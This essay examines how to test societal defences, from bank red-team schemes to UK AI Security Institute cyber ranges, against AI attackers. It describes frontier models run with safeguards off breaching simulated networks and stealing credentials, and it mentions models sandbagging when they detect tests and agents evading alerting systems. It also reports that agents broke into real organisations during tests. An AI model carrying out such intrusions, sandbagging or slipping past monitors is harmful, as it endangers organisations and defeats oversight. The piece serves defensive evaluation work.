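# Testing society's defences against AI attackers without creating the danger

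## What are societal defences, and how are they normally tested?

A societal defence is any technical, institutional or human safeguard outside an AI model that prevents, limits or repairs harm from an attack. Examples include firewalls, vaccine stockpiles, and bank clerks who phone customers back before releasing large payments. Governments and AI researchers now want to know whether such defences would hold against attackers who use capable AI, or against AI systems acting without human direction. The surest test is to stage an attack and see which defences fail, as banks and armed forces already do with human attackers. With AI, this method appears to create the danger it is meant to guard against, because an attacker strong enough to make the test informative is dangerous to build and run.

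Hardening means changing systems in advance so that attacks on them fail or do less damage. A software company hardens its accounts when it requires a second proof of identity at login. A water utility can separate the computers that run its pumps from its office network, so that someone who breaks in through an employee's email can't reach the pumps. Companies that make DNA to order can check each requested sequence for dangerous genes before producing it, which is called DNA synthesis screening. A helpdesk can make fraud harder by verifying callers' identities before resetting their passwords.

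The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, sorts societal defences by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. It calls the combined ability resilience. In a cyberattack, login checks and regular searches for weaknesses help a society resist. Splitting networks into sealed parts helps it absorb the attack, since backup systems can carry on the critical work while staff isolate the infected machines. Rebuilding from offline backups helps it recover, and rules that reward good security and collect incident reports help everyone adapt before the next attack.

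### Safeguards in the model and defences in the world

Societal defences differ from the protections AI companies build into their products, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and filtering inputs and outputs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by where they act in a chain of events: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it harmfully, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Refusals, filters and limits on access act on the first two steps, while societal defences take the capability as given and act on the rest.

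In Bernardi and colleagues' running example, a criminal has a model write phishing emails, which trick staff into giving away access. The target company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and addresses off the internet. It can train employees to recognise the emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files so that a successful trick gains the criminal little. It can also plant false documents on its own servers, which makes what the criminal steals less valuable. Bernardi and colleagues offer these defences as illustrations and make no claim about how well any of them works.

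They do argue that safeguards in the model are not enough on their own, partly because training costs are falling. The computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As prices fall, more developers can build a given capability, and some of them will release it with no safeguards. Another reason is that developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, which a small team can do cheaply. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can take back an open-weight release, and that a thief who stole the parameters of a closed model could remove its safeguards in the same way. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of that kind.

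### How testers attack a defence when the enemy is human

The mildest test is an audit. An auditor compares a system with a list of requirements (such as whether a backup exists and whether anyone enforces the password rules) and reports what is missing, without trying to break in. Penetration testers do try to break in, usually to one system at a time. According to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's manual for testing financial firms, a penetration test gives a detailed picture of technical flaws but does not cover a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

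A red team does that larger job. It consists of people or machines authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red team is given a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and may get there by breaking into a server, going through a supplier or tricking an employee. The defenders, or blue team, often don't know about the test, so the exercise also tests whether they notice the attack.

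A red team has to decide how strong an enemy to imitate. Bank regulators in Britain and the EU base this decision on intelligence about real attackers, an approach they call threat-led penetration testing. The British scheme, CBEST, has run since 2014. The Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, describes each party's role. The regulator names the services whose failure would threaten the firm, its clients or the financial system. A small control group inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else. An accredited intelligence company studies the firm from outside, works out which real groups might attack it and how, and writes scenarios based on its findings. Accredited penetration testers turn the scenarios into a plan and carry it out. The regulator then supervises the repairs.

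The Bank of England reports that the whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average, including roughly ten weeks for gathering intelligence and fourteen for the attack. The testers work on live systems unless law or ethics forbids it, and the control group can stop them at any time. If a scenario would end in destruction, the testers may go as far as the point where a real attacker could do the damage, but no further. The Bank concedes that this is not a full test.

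Testers also face limits that real attackers do not, since a hostile group may prepare for months and break any law. To compensate, the ECB lets the target firm give testers information that an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained anyway. If the testers get stuck, the firm may give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, but it should not switch off its security controls or give them direct access to their target. A leg-up keeps a time-limited test useful, but the later stages of the attack then rest on the assumption that somebody would have got through the earlier ones.

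The ECB and the EU's national central banks published the European scheme, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025 (ECB, 2025), now requires such testing for the financial firms that supervisors select, normally at least once every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). A firm that takes a TIBER-EU test receives a description of its strengths and weaknesses rather than a pass or fail.

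The tests mostly find ordinary weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which the simulated attackers were mainly highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They exploited unpatched machines, weak passwords, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets, poorly tuned alarms, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics across the year's tests, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how many tactics failed. The list of weaknesses is a fair guide to what hardening means in practice, and little of it requires new technology.

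### Eligible Receiver, the test that changed minds

The classic example of a red team changing policy is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US military exercise held in June 1997. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructs it from declassified documents that he published for the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. A team from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, which in the scenario wanted to force a change in American policy. The team first targeted power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities, then the military's own telephone, fax and computer networks. Another part of the exercise, not publicly known until the documents were released, involved hostage-taking and the seizure of a ship.

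The attackers used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet, yet they got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade the military's command and control. The team's chief targeting officer recalled, "We had the Blue Team on the run by the third day," and added that they had played only about 30% of what they could have. The result was hard to dismiss in large part because a hostile state could presumably do at least as much as a team with ordinary tools. If the defenders had won, they would have learned much less about how they would fare against a better-equipped enemy.

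In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, which later grew into US Cyber Command. Martelle argues that the exercise led directly to the command. This is plausible, but real intruders also broke into military systems only months after the exercise, in an episode called SOLAR SUNRISE. According to a briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, these break-ins confirmed the exercise's findings, including unresolved legal questions and the lack of an effective warning system. It is therefore impossible to say how far the exercise alone would have moved the Pentagon. Some of the testimony also comes from the red team's leaders, who have campaigned for years to have the story declassified and have a stake in its being seen as important.

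*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the US government follow this example at AI companies, with intelligence agencies attacking the companies' infrastructure and private specialists trying to corrupt the models. The proposal covers attacks on AI systems, but attacks carried out by AI are the harder case.

### What an AI attacker changes

Threat intelligence is based mainly on past attacks. CBEST scenarios draw on real cyberattacks, and the Bank of England prefers what is "probable rather than theoretically possible". This works well for human attackers because it stops testers from giving them unrealistic abilities, but it offers little guidance about an attacker with no record. The ECB allows a limited exception in TIBER-EU tests, where one of the three scenarios may be a "scenario-X", which can use techniques that nobody has seen yet but that experts expect.

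There is some evidence that attackers already use AI. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations, and the Bank of England lists AI-driven automation among the techniques of the most capable attackers. A model that runs much of an attack itself would change the problem further.

The most obvious change with AI attackers is speed. A CBEST test measures, among other things, whether security staff spot an intruder and react in time, which depends on how fast the intruder moves. Software does not need to sleep or wait for colleagues, so monitoring that catches a human team on its third day could be useless against a program that finishes in an afternoon.

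AI also changes the number of attempts an attacker can make. A human team has to choose where to spend its effort, but someone running a model can start as many copies as the available computing allows. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker about a 1% chance of getting in at least once, and a thousand give about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000), provided that the attempts are independent. They often aren't, because a patched machine blocks the same trick every time, but an attacker who varies the trick or the target gets closer to that figure. If each attempt costs little, a defence that works by making attacks expensive becomes much less effective. Many simultaneous attacks could also overwhelm the specialists who repair the damage, which a test of a single bank would not show.

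AI could also broaden an attacker's skills. The attacker profiles in a threat-led test tie abilities to types of attacker, so a state has custom-built tools, while a fraudster relies on deceiving people by telephone. A capable model could write malicious code and persuasive emails in the target's own language for someone with none of these skills. Testers could then no longer judge what a small criminal group can do from its profile.

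The size of these advantages depends on the model, so testers have to run one to measure them. In a test of defences, an attacker model is an AI model run as the attacker. Testers usually run it with safeguards off, meaning that they reduce its refusals or misuse filters so that they can see its full capability. If the model refuses to attack, testers learn nothing about the defence, and a hostile user with an open-weight model would not face that refusal.

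### How much testing has happened so far

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts at resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as the procedures companies follow after a cyberattack, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how most of these measures perform when AI is involved, and the examples in their report's table of defences come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI.

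Defences that haven't been tested against AI attackers may still work. A login check that stops a human thief may well stop an AI one, and nobody has shown that the older defences collapse. But without tests, those who pay for a defence cannot tell a good one from a bad one, and the sums spent so far are small. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect societal systems. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone.

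Defences also depend on one another, so they are hard to test one at a time. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports were ready to reopen fairly quickly, and they would have done well in a test of the airports alone. But flights stayed disrupted because the roads and railways were not working and airline staff could not get to work.

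## Why does testing against a capable AI attacker seem circular?

Four premises produce the difficulty:

1. A passed test vouches for a defence only against attackers no stronger than the one that tried it.
2. The attacker to worry about is a very capable AI.
3. To try the defence against such an attacker, somebody has to build one, or at least run it.
4. Building or running it creates the hazard that the defence is supposed to protect against.

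Together these premises imply that nobody can validate a defence against capable AI without first creating the hazard. The argument is valid, so avoiding its conclusion requires finding a premise that is false, or less true than it looks. Each premise can be questioned. Defenders might predict a strong attacker's results from a weaker one's, or prove a defence sound without attacking it at all. They might decide that a very capable AI isn't the attacker to plan for. Somebody may already have built the attacker for other reasons, in which case testers only have to run it. And a sealed test network might make running it safe.

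The forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* similarly claims that an AI that protects people from a hostile AI needs broadly all of the hostile AI's capabilities, because both have to understand the same systems and search them for the same weaknesses. It concludes that "we cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI". The introduction warns that the thesis is not well argued for and may be too strong. If the thesis is right, though, defence itself requires building something dangerous, and not only testing.

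### Does a pass carry over to a stronger attacker?

A toy model with invented numbers supports the first premise. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, numbered 1 to 100 by difficulty, and anyone can find the flaws numbered up to their own capability. A tester of capability 60 finds the first 60 flaws, and the owner fixes them. The tester tries again, finds nothing, and the system passes. An attacker of capability 80 then finds 20 flaws, numbers 61 to 80.

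If one flaw is enough to get in, this attacker gets in as surely as it would have before the test. The repairs did shut out everyone of capability 60 or less. But the second test would have found nothing whether the system had 40 flaws left or none, so the owner learned nothing from it about the hard flaws.

Something close to this happened in 2026. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which tested a model from the American company Anthropic on two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for running and measuring attacks. The model finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*,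 a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network in 6 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains some of the confusion that followed. There was an early internal version and a much stronger one from April, and some people were comparing the wrong one with its rivals.

The clean result on Cooling Tower lasted only a few weeks before a model with the same name overturned it. AISI never presented the April result as good news for industrial systems. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also limited each run to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit, so someone with the same model and more money would also be a stronger attacker.

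Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes a real counterpart to the 100 flaws. The Firefox team first searched its code with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs. It then searched with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more. This isn't a clean experiment, because the team may have put more effort into the later search, but the older model probably missed many bugs.

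Mozilla concludes from this that defenders will eventually find every bug, because the number of defects is finite and an elite human researcher could have found every bug the model did. In the toy model, this means that the scale of difficulty has a top and defenders are getting close to it. If that were right, testing would no longer be circular for software like Firefox, since an attacker beyond the top of the scale would have nothing extra to find. But the evidence is thin, because we can infer little about the bugs that Mythos Preview missed from the fact that people could have found the 271 it caught. Mozilla also admits that AI-written code could make programs too complicated for people to follow, which would extend the scale as defenders moved up it.

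The toy model is also unrealistic because it puts all flaws on one scale that is the same for everyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) provides a counterexample. It describes an adversary trained to play the board game Go against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary won 94 games out of 100, though its training used only 8% of the computing power that had gone into training that version of KataGo. One of its tricks was to lure KataGo into building a large circular group of stones that could then be captured, which is simple enough that a person can learn it and win unaided. The adversary had the advantage of being able to sample the moves KataGo was likely to make. Even so, the result shows that a system that easily beats strong opponents can lose to a weak one that plays in an unusual way.

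This means that a weak tester may find something serious. It also means that the first premise overstates what a pass shows, because attackers weaker than the tester may exploit flaws it missed. Suppose the tester of capability 60 overlooks one in ten of the flaws it ought to find. Six easy flaws then remain, so the attacker of capability 80 has up to 26 to choose from, and some attackers weaker than the tester can also get in.

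### How much does a pass prove about the same attacker?

If the testers run their model ten times and it never gets in, how safe is the system against an attacker who uses exactly the same model, rather than a stronger one?

Let *p* be the true probability of a breach in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* that would produce *n* clean runs at least 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound is about 26% for ten runs and about 9.5% for 30. A bound of 5% requires 59 clean runs, and a bound of 1% requires 299. For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a close enough approximation.

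After ten clean runs, the testers can't rule out a probability of one in four, but the true probability may well be zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to AI systems trained by trial and error, and shows how failures increase the number of runs needed. Showing with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 132 with three. Defenders would also normally repair whatever flaw let the attacker in, which makes it a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

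A bound of 9.5% per run is little reassurance if an attacker can afford many runs. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's figures for a cyber range run of 100 million tokens, which costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, it costs roughly $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the true breach probability were 9.5%, twenty independent runs would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once and would cost $1,700 at the highest of these prices. The models are not equally good attackers, so the cheapest may be much less likely to succeed on each run.

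Treating each run as separate evidence also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten copies of one model, with the same instructions and the same target, will tend to try the same things, so ten runs may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. The test also assumes that the model is trying to succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. A clean record might then be no evidence of what the model would do outside the test.

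Kaur is mainly concerned with a different kind of test, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model, but the mathematics also applies to defences. She asks how far a result should move someone's belief. That depends on the ratio of the result's probability if the system is bad to its probability if the system is good. She takes a benchmark of 520 prompts and two hypotheses, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of half that. A completely clean result has a ratio of 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely would move from 50% to about 44% for the worse one. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and half that, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds of the worse one tenfold. Clean results are therefore good evidence about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones, which include most catastrophes.

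The same ratio determines how useful an attacker is for testing. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a procedure breaks a bad system 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. A single failure to break in then cuts the odds that the system is bad by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the procedure breaks good and bad systems equally often, a failure to break in is no evidence that the system is good, however high the procedure's success rate.

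A weak attacker almost never exploits a flaw that requires a strong attacker, so it fails about as reliably against a system with such flaws as against a system with none. Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence that the system would withstand a strong attacker, even if the weak attacker is run a million times.

### Finding flaws and certifying their absence

Weak testers are still useful. The forum post on symmetry notes that an attacker has to show that one flaw exists, whereas a defender has to show that there are none. Even a weak tester who breaks in has shown that a flaw exists. For example, the 22 bugs that the older model found in Firefox were real.

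Finding flaws therefore avoids the circularity. Testers can start with people and publicly available models, and each flaw they find makes the effort worthwhile. They don't need a frontier model to find the ordinary weaknesses that keep appearing in British bank tests. Certifying defences is still circular, because a certificate is a claim about all flaws, including those the tester couldn't see.

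One statistical method uses the flaws testers have found to estimate how much they have missed. It counts the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If there are six of these after 200 test runs, a rough estimate of the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind is 6 in 200, or 3%. If every kind has appeared many times, there is probably little left to find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops this idea into an upper bound on that chance, which stays valid no matter when testers decide to stop. To try out the method, the researchers took 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset and simulated 1,000 evaluations, each using 3,000 sessions drawn at random. Because they had the whole collection, they could calculate the true chance of an unseen failure and compare it with the bound.

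This is better than having no estimate, but it only predicts what the same tester would find in its next run. It does not extend to a stronger attacker. We cannot work out how many flaws take a capability between 61 and 80 to find from the number that a tester of capability 60 has seen once or twice.

The other way to get a certificate is to prove that whole categories of flaw are absent, rather than search for individual flaws. The forum post gives the example of formally verified software, where engineers prove this mathematically. Such a proof doesn't depend on the strength of any tester, so the first premise doesn't hold where the method works.

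### Who is the attacker, and does a test have to create it?

The premise that defenders must plan for a very capable AI is the easiest to reject, at least for a while. Most organisations will never interest the strongest attacker in the world. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into tiers and notes that companies can already buy tests that imitate persistent criminal groups and some leading hacking institutions, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate a state with large resources, so a commercial test offers little assurance against one. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such tests, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring it business. Testers were thus unable to fully imitate the strongest attackers even before AI, and most firms have responded by not worrying about the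 top tier.

AI attackers don't stay in fixed tiers, because the capabilities of today's best closed models may be free to download within months. In AISI's tests during 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has narrowed since. The Decoder reports a gap of about four months in its headline comparison and about seven on the simulated corporate network. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the most recent jumps, but a defender who plans only for weak attackers is relying on an assumption that someone will have to recheck every few months.

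The premise that testers must create the attacker holds fully only for attackers more capable than any that exist. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, would exist even if nobody had ever proposed testing a water company's defences against it. When developers have already made a capable model for commercial reasons, testers add only the risk of running it, probably with safeguards off. Testing against a more capable attacker would require somebody to create a new danger on purpose, and some people think that no hardening could hold against a superintelligence anyway.

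Running the attacker creates a risk of harm, but the risk is often small. Over two weeks, staff at AISI used a range of frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform, a separate replica that holds no real data and serves no real users. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But in 2026, some AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during other tests. It therefore makes sense to compare the risk of a test with its possible benefits.

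### When is the test worth its risk?

A simple rule is to run the test if

(fall in breach probability × loss from a breach) > (probability of an accident in the test × loss from the accident).

A test lowers the probability of a breach only through the repairs that follow it, so it has no value if nobody acts on its findings. In an invented example, with losses in arbitrary units, the test and repairs lower the probability of a breach by 10 percentage points, and a breach would cause a loss of 100, so the expected gain is 10. The test also has a 2% chance of causing an accident with a loss of 200, so the expected loss is 4. The test is worth running, and would be at any accident probability below 5% (10 divided by 200).

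The fall should include only what this test adds. If a weaker, harmless stand-in would find enough flaws to deliver 7 of the 10 points, the dangerous attacker adds only 3 points, worth 3 units, which no longer justifies a cost of 4. Overcounting is probably the most common reason the rule gives the wrong answer in practice, because anyone who wants to run the exciting test will be tempted to credit it with the whole fall.

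Suppose the 10 points came from two guesses: a 50% chance that somebody attacks with such a model, and repairs that cut the attacker's chance of success by 20 points. If a hostile party is certain to get the same attacker soon and use it, the gain doubles to 20. The accident may also do less harm. If half of the loss of 200 was damage from the attacker model leaking to criminals, most of that half disappears when they will soon have an equivalent model anyway. If instead no hostile party is close to having such a model, and the chance of an attack is only 5%, the gain falls to 1.

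| Situation (all numbers invented) | Gain from the test | Expected cost of an accident | Break-even accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 points × 100 = 10 | 2% × 200 = 4 | 5% |
| A stand-in already delivers 7 points | 3 points × 100 = 3 | 2% × 200 = 4 | 1.5% |
| A hostile party will soon have the same attacker | 20 points × 100 = 20 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 20% |
| No hostile party is close to having it | 1 point × 100 = 1 | 2% × 200 = 4 | 0.5% |
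| An accident would be irreversible | 10 points × 100 = 10 | 2% × 10,000 = 200 | 0.1% |

When the attacker is a hostile party, testing helps only if the repairs are finished before the attack. The British bank tests take 9 to 12 months, which is longer than open-weight models currently lag behind the leading models. A test that slow could end after the break-in.

Irreversible losses are harder to handle. If an accident could release something that can't be recalled, the loss might be 10,000 units instead of 200, and the test fails the rule by a wide margin. A breach might be irreversible too, which would increase the benefit of testing and could make the test worthwhile again. But a defender can often postpone the test until isolation improves, rather than risk an accident that can't be undone. Small risks also add up across a testing programme. Twenty tests with a 2% accident risk each have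 a 33% chance of at least one accident, which is bearable if each accident does only minor, repairable harm.

The accident probability is the number in the rule that people know least about, and the arithmetic of clean runs applies to it too. After ten tests without an accident, a laboratory can claim, at 95% confidence, only that the risk per test is below 26%. To show from its record alone that it meets the 5% threshold of the starting example, it would need 59 tests without an accident. For the 0.1% threshold it would need about 3,000, all run with the attacker whose safety is in question.

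## What have isolated test networks and copied systems shown?

The simplest way to lower the risk of an accident is to give the attacker model a target that nobody depends on. The target can be a cyber range, which exists only for tests, or a staging copy of a system that people use. A range mostly measures how good the attacker is, while a copy can show whether a particular organisation's defences work.

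### How an attack on a cyber range works

Each range at AISI contains weaknesses that form a chain of attack. Mythos Preview attacked The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate network that AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours to complete.

The testers give the model a goal, which in The Last Ones is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model must map the network, break into one machine after another, collect login details and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. It starts inside the network, so the run does not include the initial break-in.

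*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes the equipment. The model controls a machine with Kali Linux, a free operating system that includes many hacking tools, plus some extra security software. A language model can only write text, so a separate program runs each command and returns the output. The model reads the output, reasons about it in writing and issues its next command. A long attack produces more text than the model can read at once, so the program condenses the earlier parts.

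A run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its token budget. The testers then count how many of the 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones, the model completed. This count lets them compare models even when none of them reaches the goal. In AISI's April 2026 test, for example, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

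The computing budget has a large effect on how far an attacker gets. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and a seven-step industrial range. Progress rose with the logarithm of the computing used in a run, so going from 10 million to 100 million tokens gains the attacker about as many steps as going from 1 million to 10 million. The researchers saw no plateau.

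### What The Last Ones leaves out

The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and lacks the defensive software that many real networks run. The model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere. AISI stressed these gaps when it published the April results. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to, and said it could not be sure how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

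Alarms could often stop even an attacker with the skill to complete all 32 steps. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, which then shut the intruder out, that attacker would finish the chain only 19% of the time (0.95^32). The 5% is invented, and a model might respond to monitoring by moving more quietly or finding a shorter route. Testers can't measure either effect on a range without alarms.

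The range's designers also planted its weaknesses, so a model that exploits them shows skill but does not reveal a flaw in a defence that anyone uses. To learn about a defence, testers would have to run the same model against different versions of the target, for instance with and without monitoring. AISI has mainly aimed to compare models, and in April it warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy even for that. It planned to build hardened ones with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

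### A harder range falls

The first of these plans, hardening, produced a result in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, helped review its design.

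Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The AI model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to obtain the scrambled form in which Windows stores the administrator's password for the research systems.

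AISI ran three OpenAI models with safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least 78%.

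Tests with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have shown only failed attacks on this network. AISI's staff were also surprised when GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they had predicted no model released in 2026 would do so. Even people who test attackers for a living evidently can't be relied on to forecast how long a defence they designed will last.

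The scores are harder to interpret because a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models still had no login, but they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first, so the runs don't show whether those machines would have stopped them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

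AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly with the simulated machines. That may have mattered, since the goal of the test was to steal a credential. The software had no updates from September 2026 or later. Most importantly, Zero Energy still had no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion, so these results do not test the second half of AISI's April plan.

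Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. The NCSC also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Many companies have neither its protections nor a security team that watches around the clock, so the lack of defenders in the test is a poor reason for them to dismiss the result.

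Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, had reached a more comforting conclusion about one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the capabilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "hardened", which has no agreed definition, and some may come from the head start in Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's weakness at evasion may also contribute. On Irregular's short, separate tasks, the model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time in evasion, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If evasion here means avoiding detection, a model needs that skill least on a range without a security team.

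Few results are available from tests with active defenders, and one of them comes from Alias Robotics, a company that sells such defenders. Its 2026 press release, *Operating cyber defense at AI speed*, claims that AI attackers' success on simulated networks fell from 100% to 0% when the company's own AI defended them. The release claims full prevention only "in multiple configurations", which suggests that some attacks succeeded in others. The claim is mainly a reason to test such defenders independently. If independent testers got similar results, active defenders, which AISI leaves out of its tests, would matter more than any of the protections it includes.

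### Attacking a copy of a real system

A staging copy avoids the problem of invented weaknesses because its flaws come from the owner's real system. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of AISI's research platform, which had exactly the same detection systems as the working platform. The testers assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. Its task was to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login details.

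They tried three methods:

1. A commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws, without attacking anything.
2. An AI agent attacked the staging copy by itself, with instructions to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.
3. A security researcher directed a model step by step, approved each action before it ran, and followed up the best leads by hand.

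The first method looked cheapest but needed the most human time. It produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but many described flaws that were less serious than rated or that nobody could exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered.

The other two methods both found a mistake in how the platform kept users apart. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens, and using the models over the whole project cost less than £1,000. Salaries would add a good deal to that, but AISI gives no figure for them.

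The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the AI agents' activity. A more advanced monitoring system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal, such as repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. This is direct evidence about defences that an organisation relies on, and AISI could not have got it from The Last Ones. It is weaker evidence about how staff would respond to a real attack, because AISI's security team took part in the exercise and knew an attack was coming.

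The findings applied equally to the real platform. This is the main advantage of a faithful copy, but it also means the record of a successful test contains an attack that works on that platform until someone finishes the repairs.

### Searching the code without an attack

Testers can find some flaws without a running target. The British government publishes much of its software, and *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a pilot that used frontier models to search that public code for flaws. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held weekly sessions over a month with teams from nine government organisations. The teams built their own tools.

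One team passed each collection of code through six AI stages, each checking and challenging the one before, and a person then verified the results. Another ran conventional scanning programs first, then had models look for ways to combine the findings into an attack. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding before staff costs. Some findings were critical, including one that could have let an outsider run their own code on a machine that handled updates to an important government service. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

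The number 407 doesn't measure how much safer the government became, because departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections against them. The centre warns that finding flaws is different from fixing them, and that AI agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them. Too many unverified reports could make security worse if they kept experts from more urgent work.

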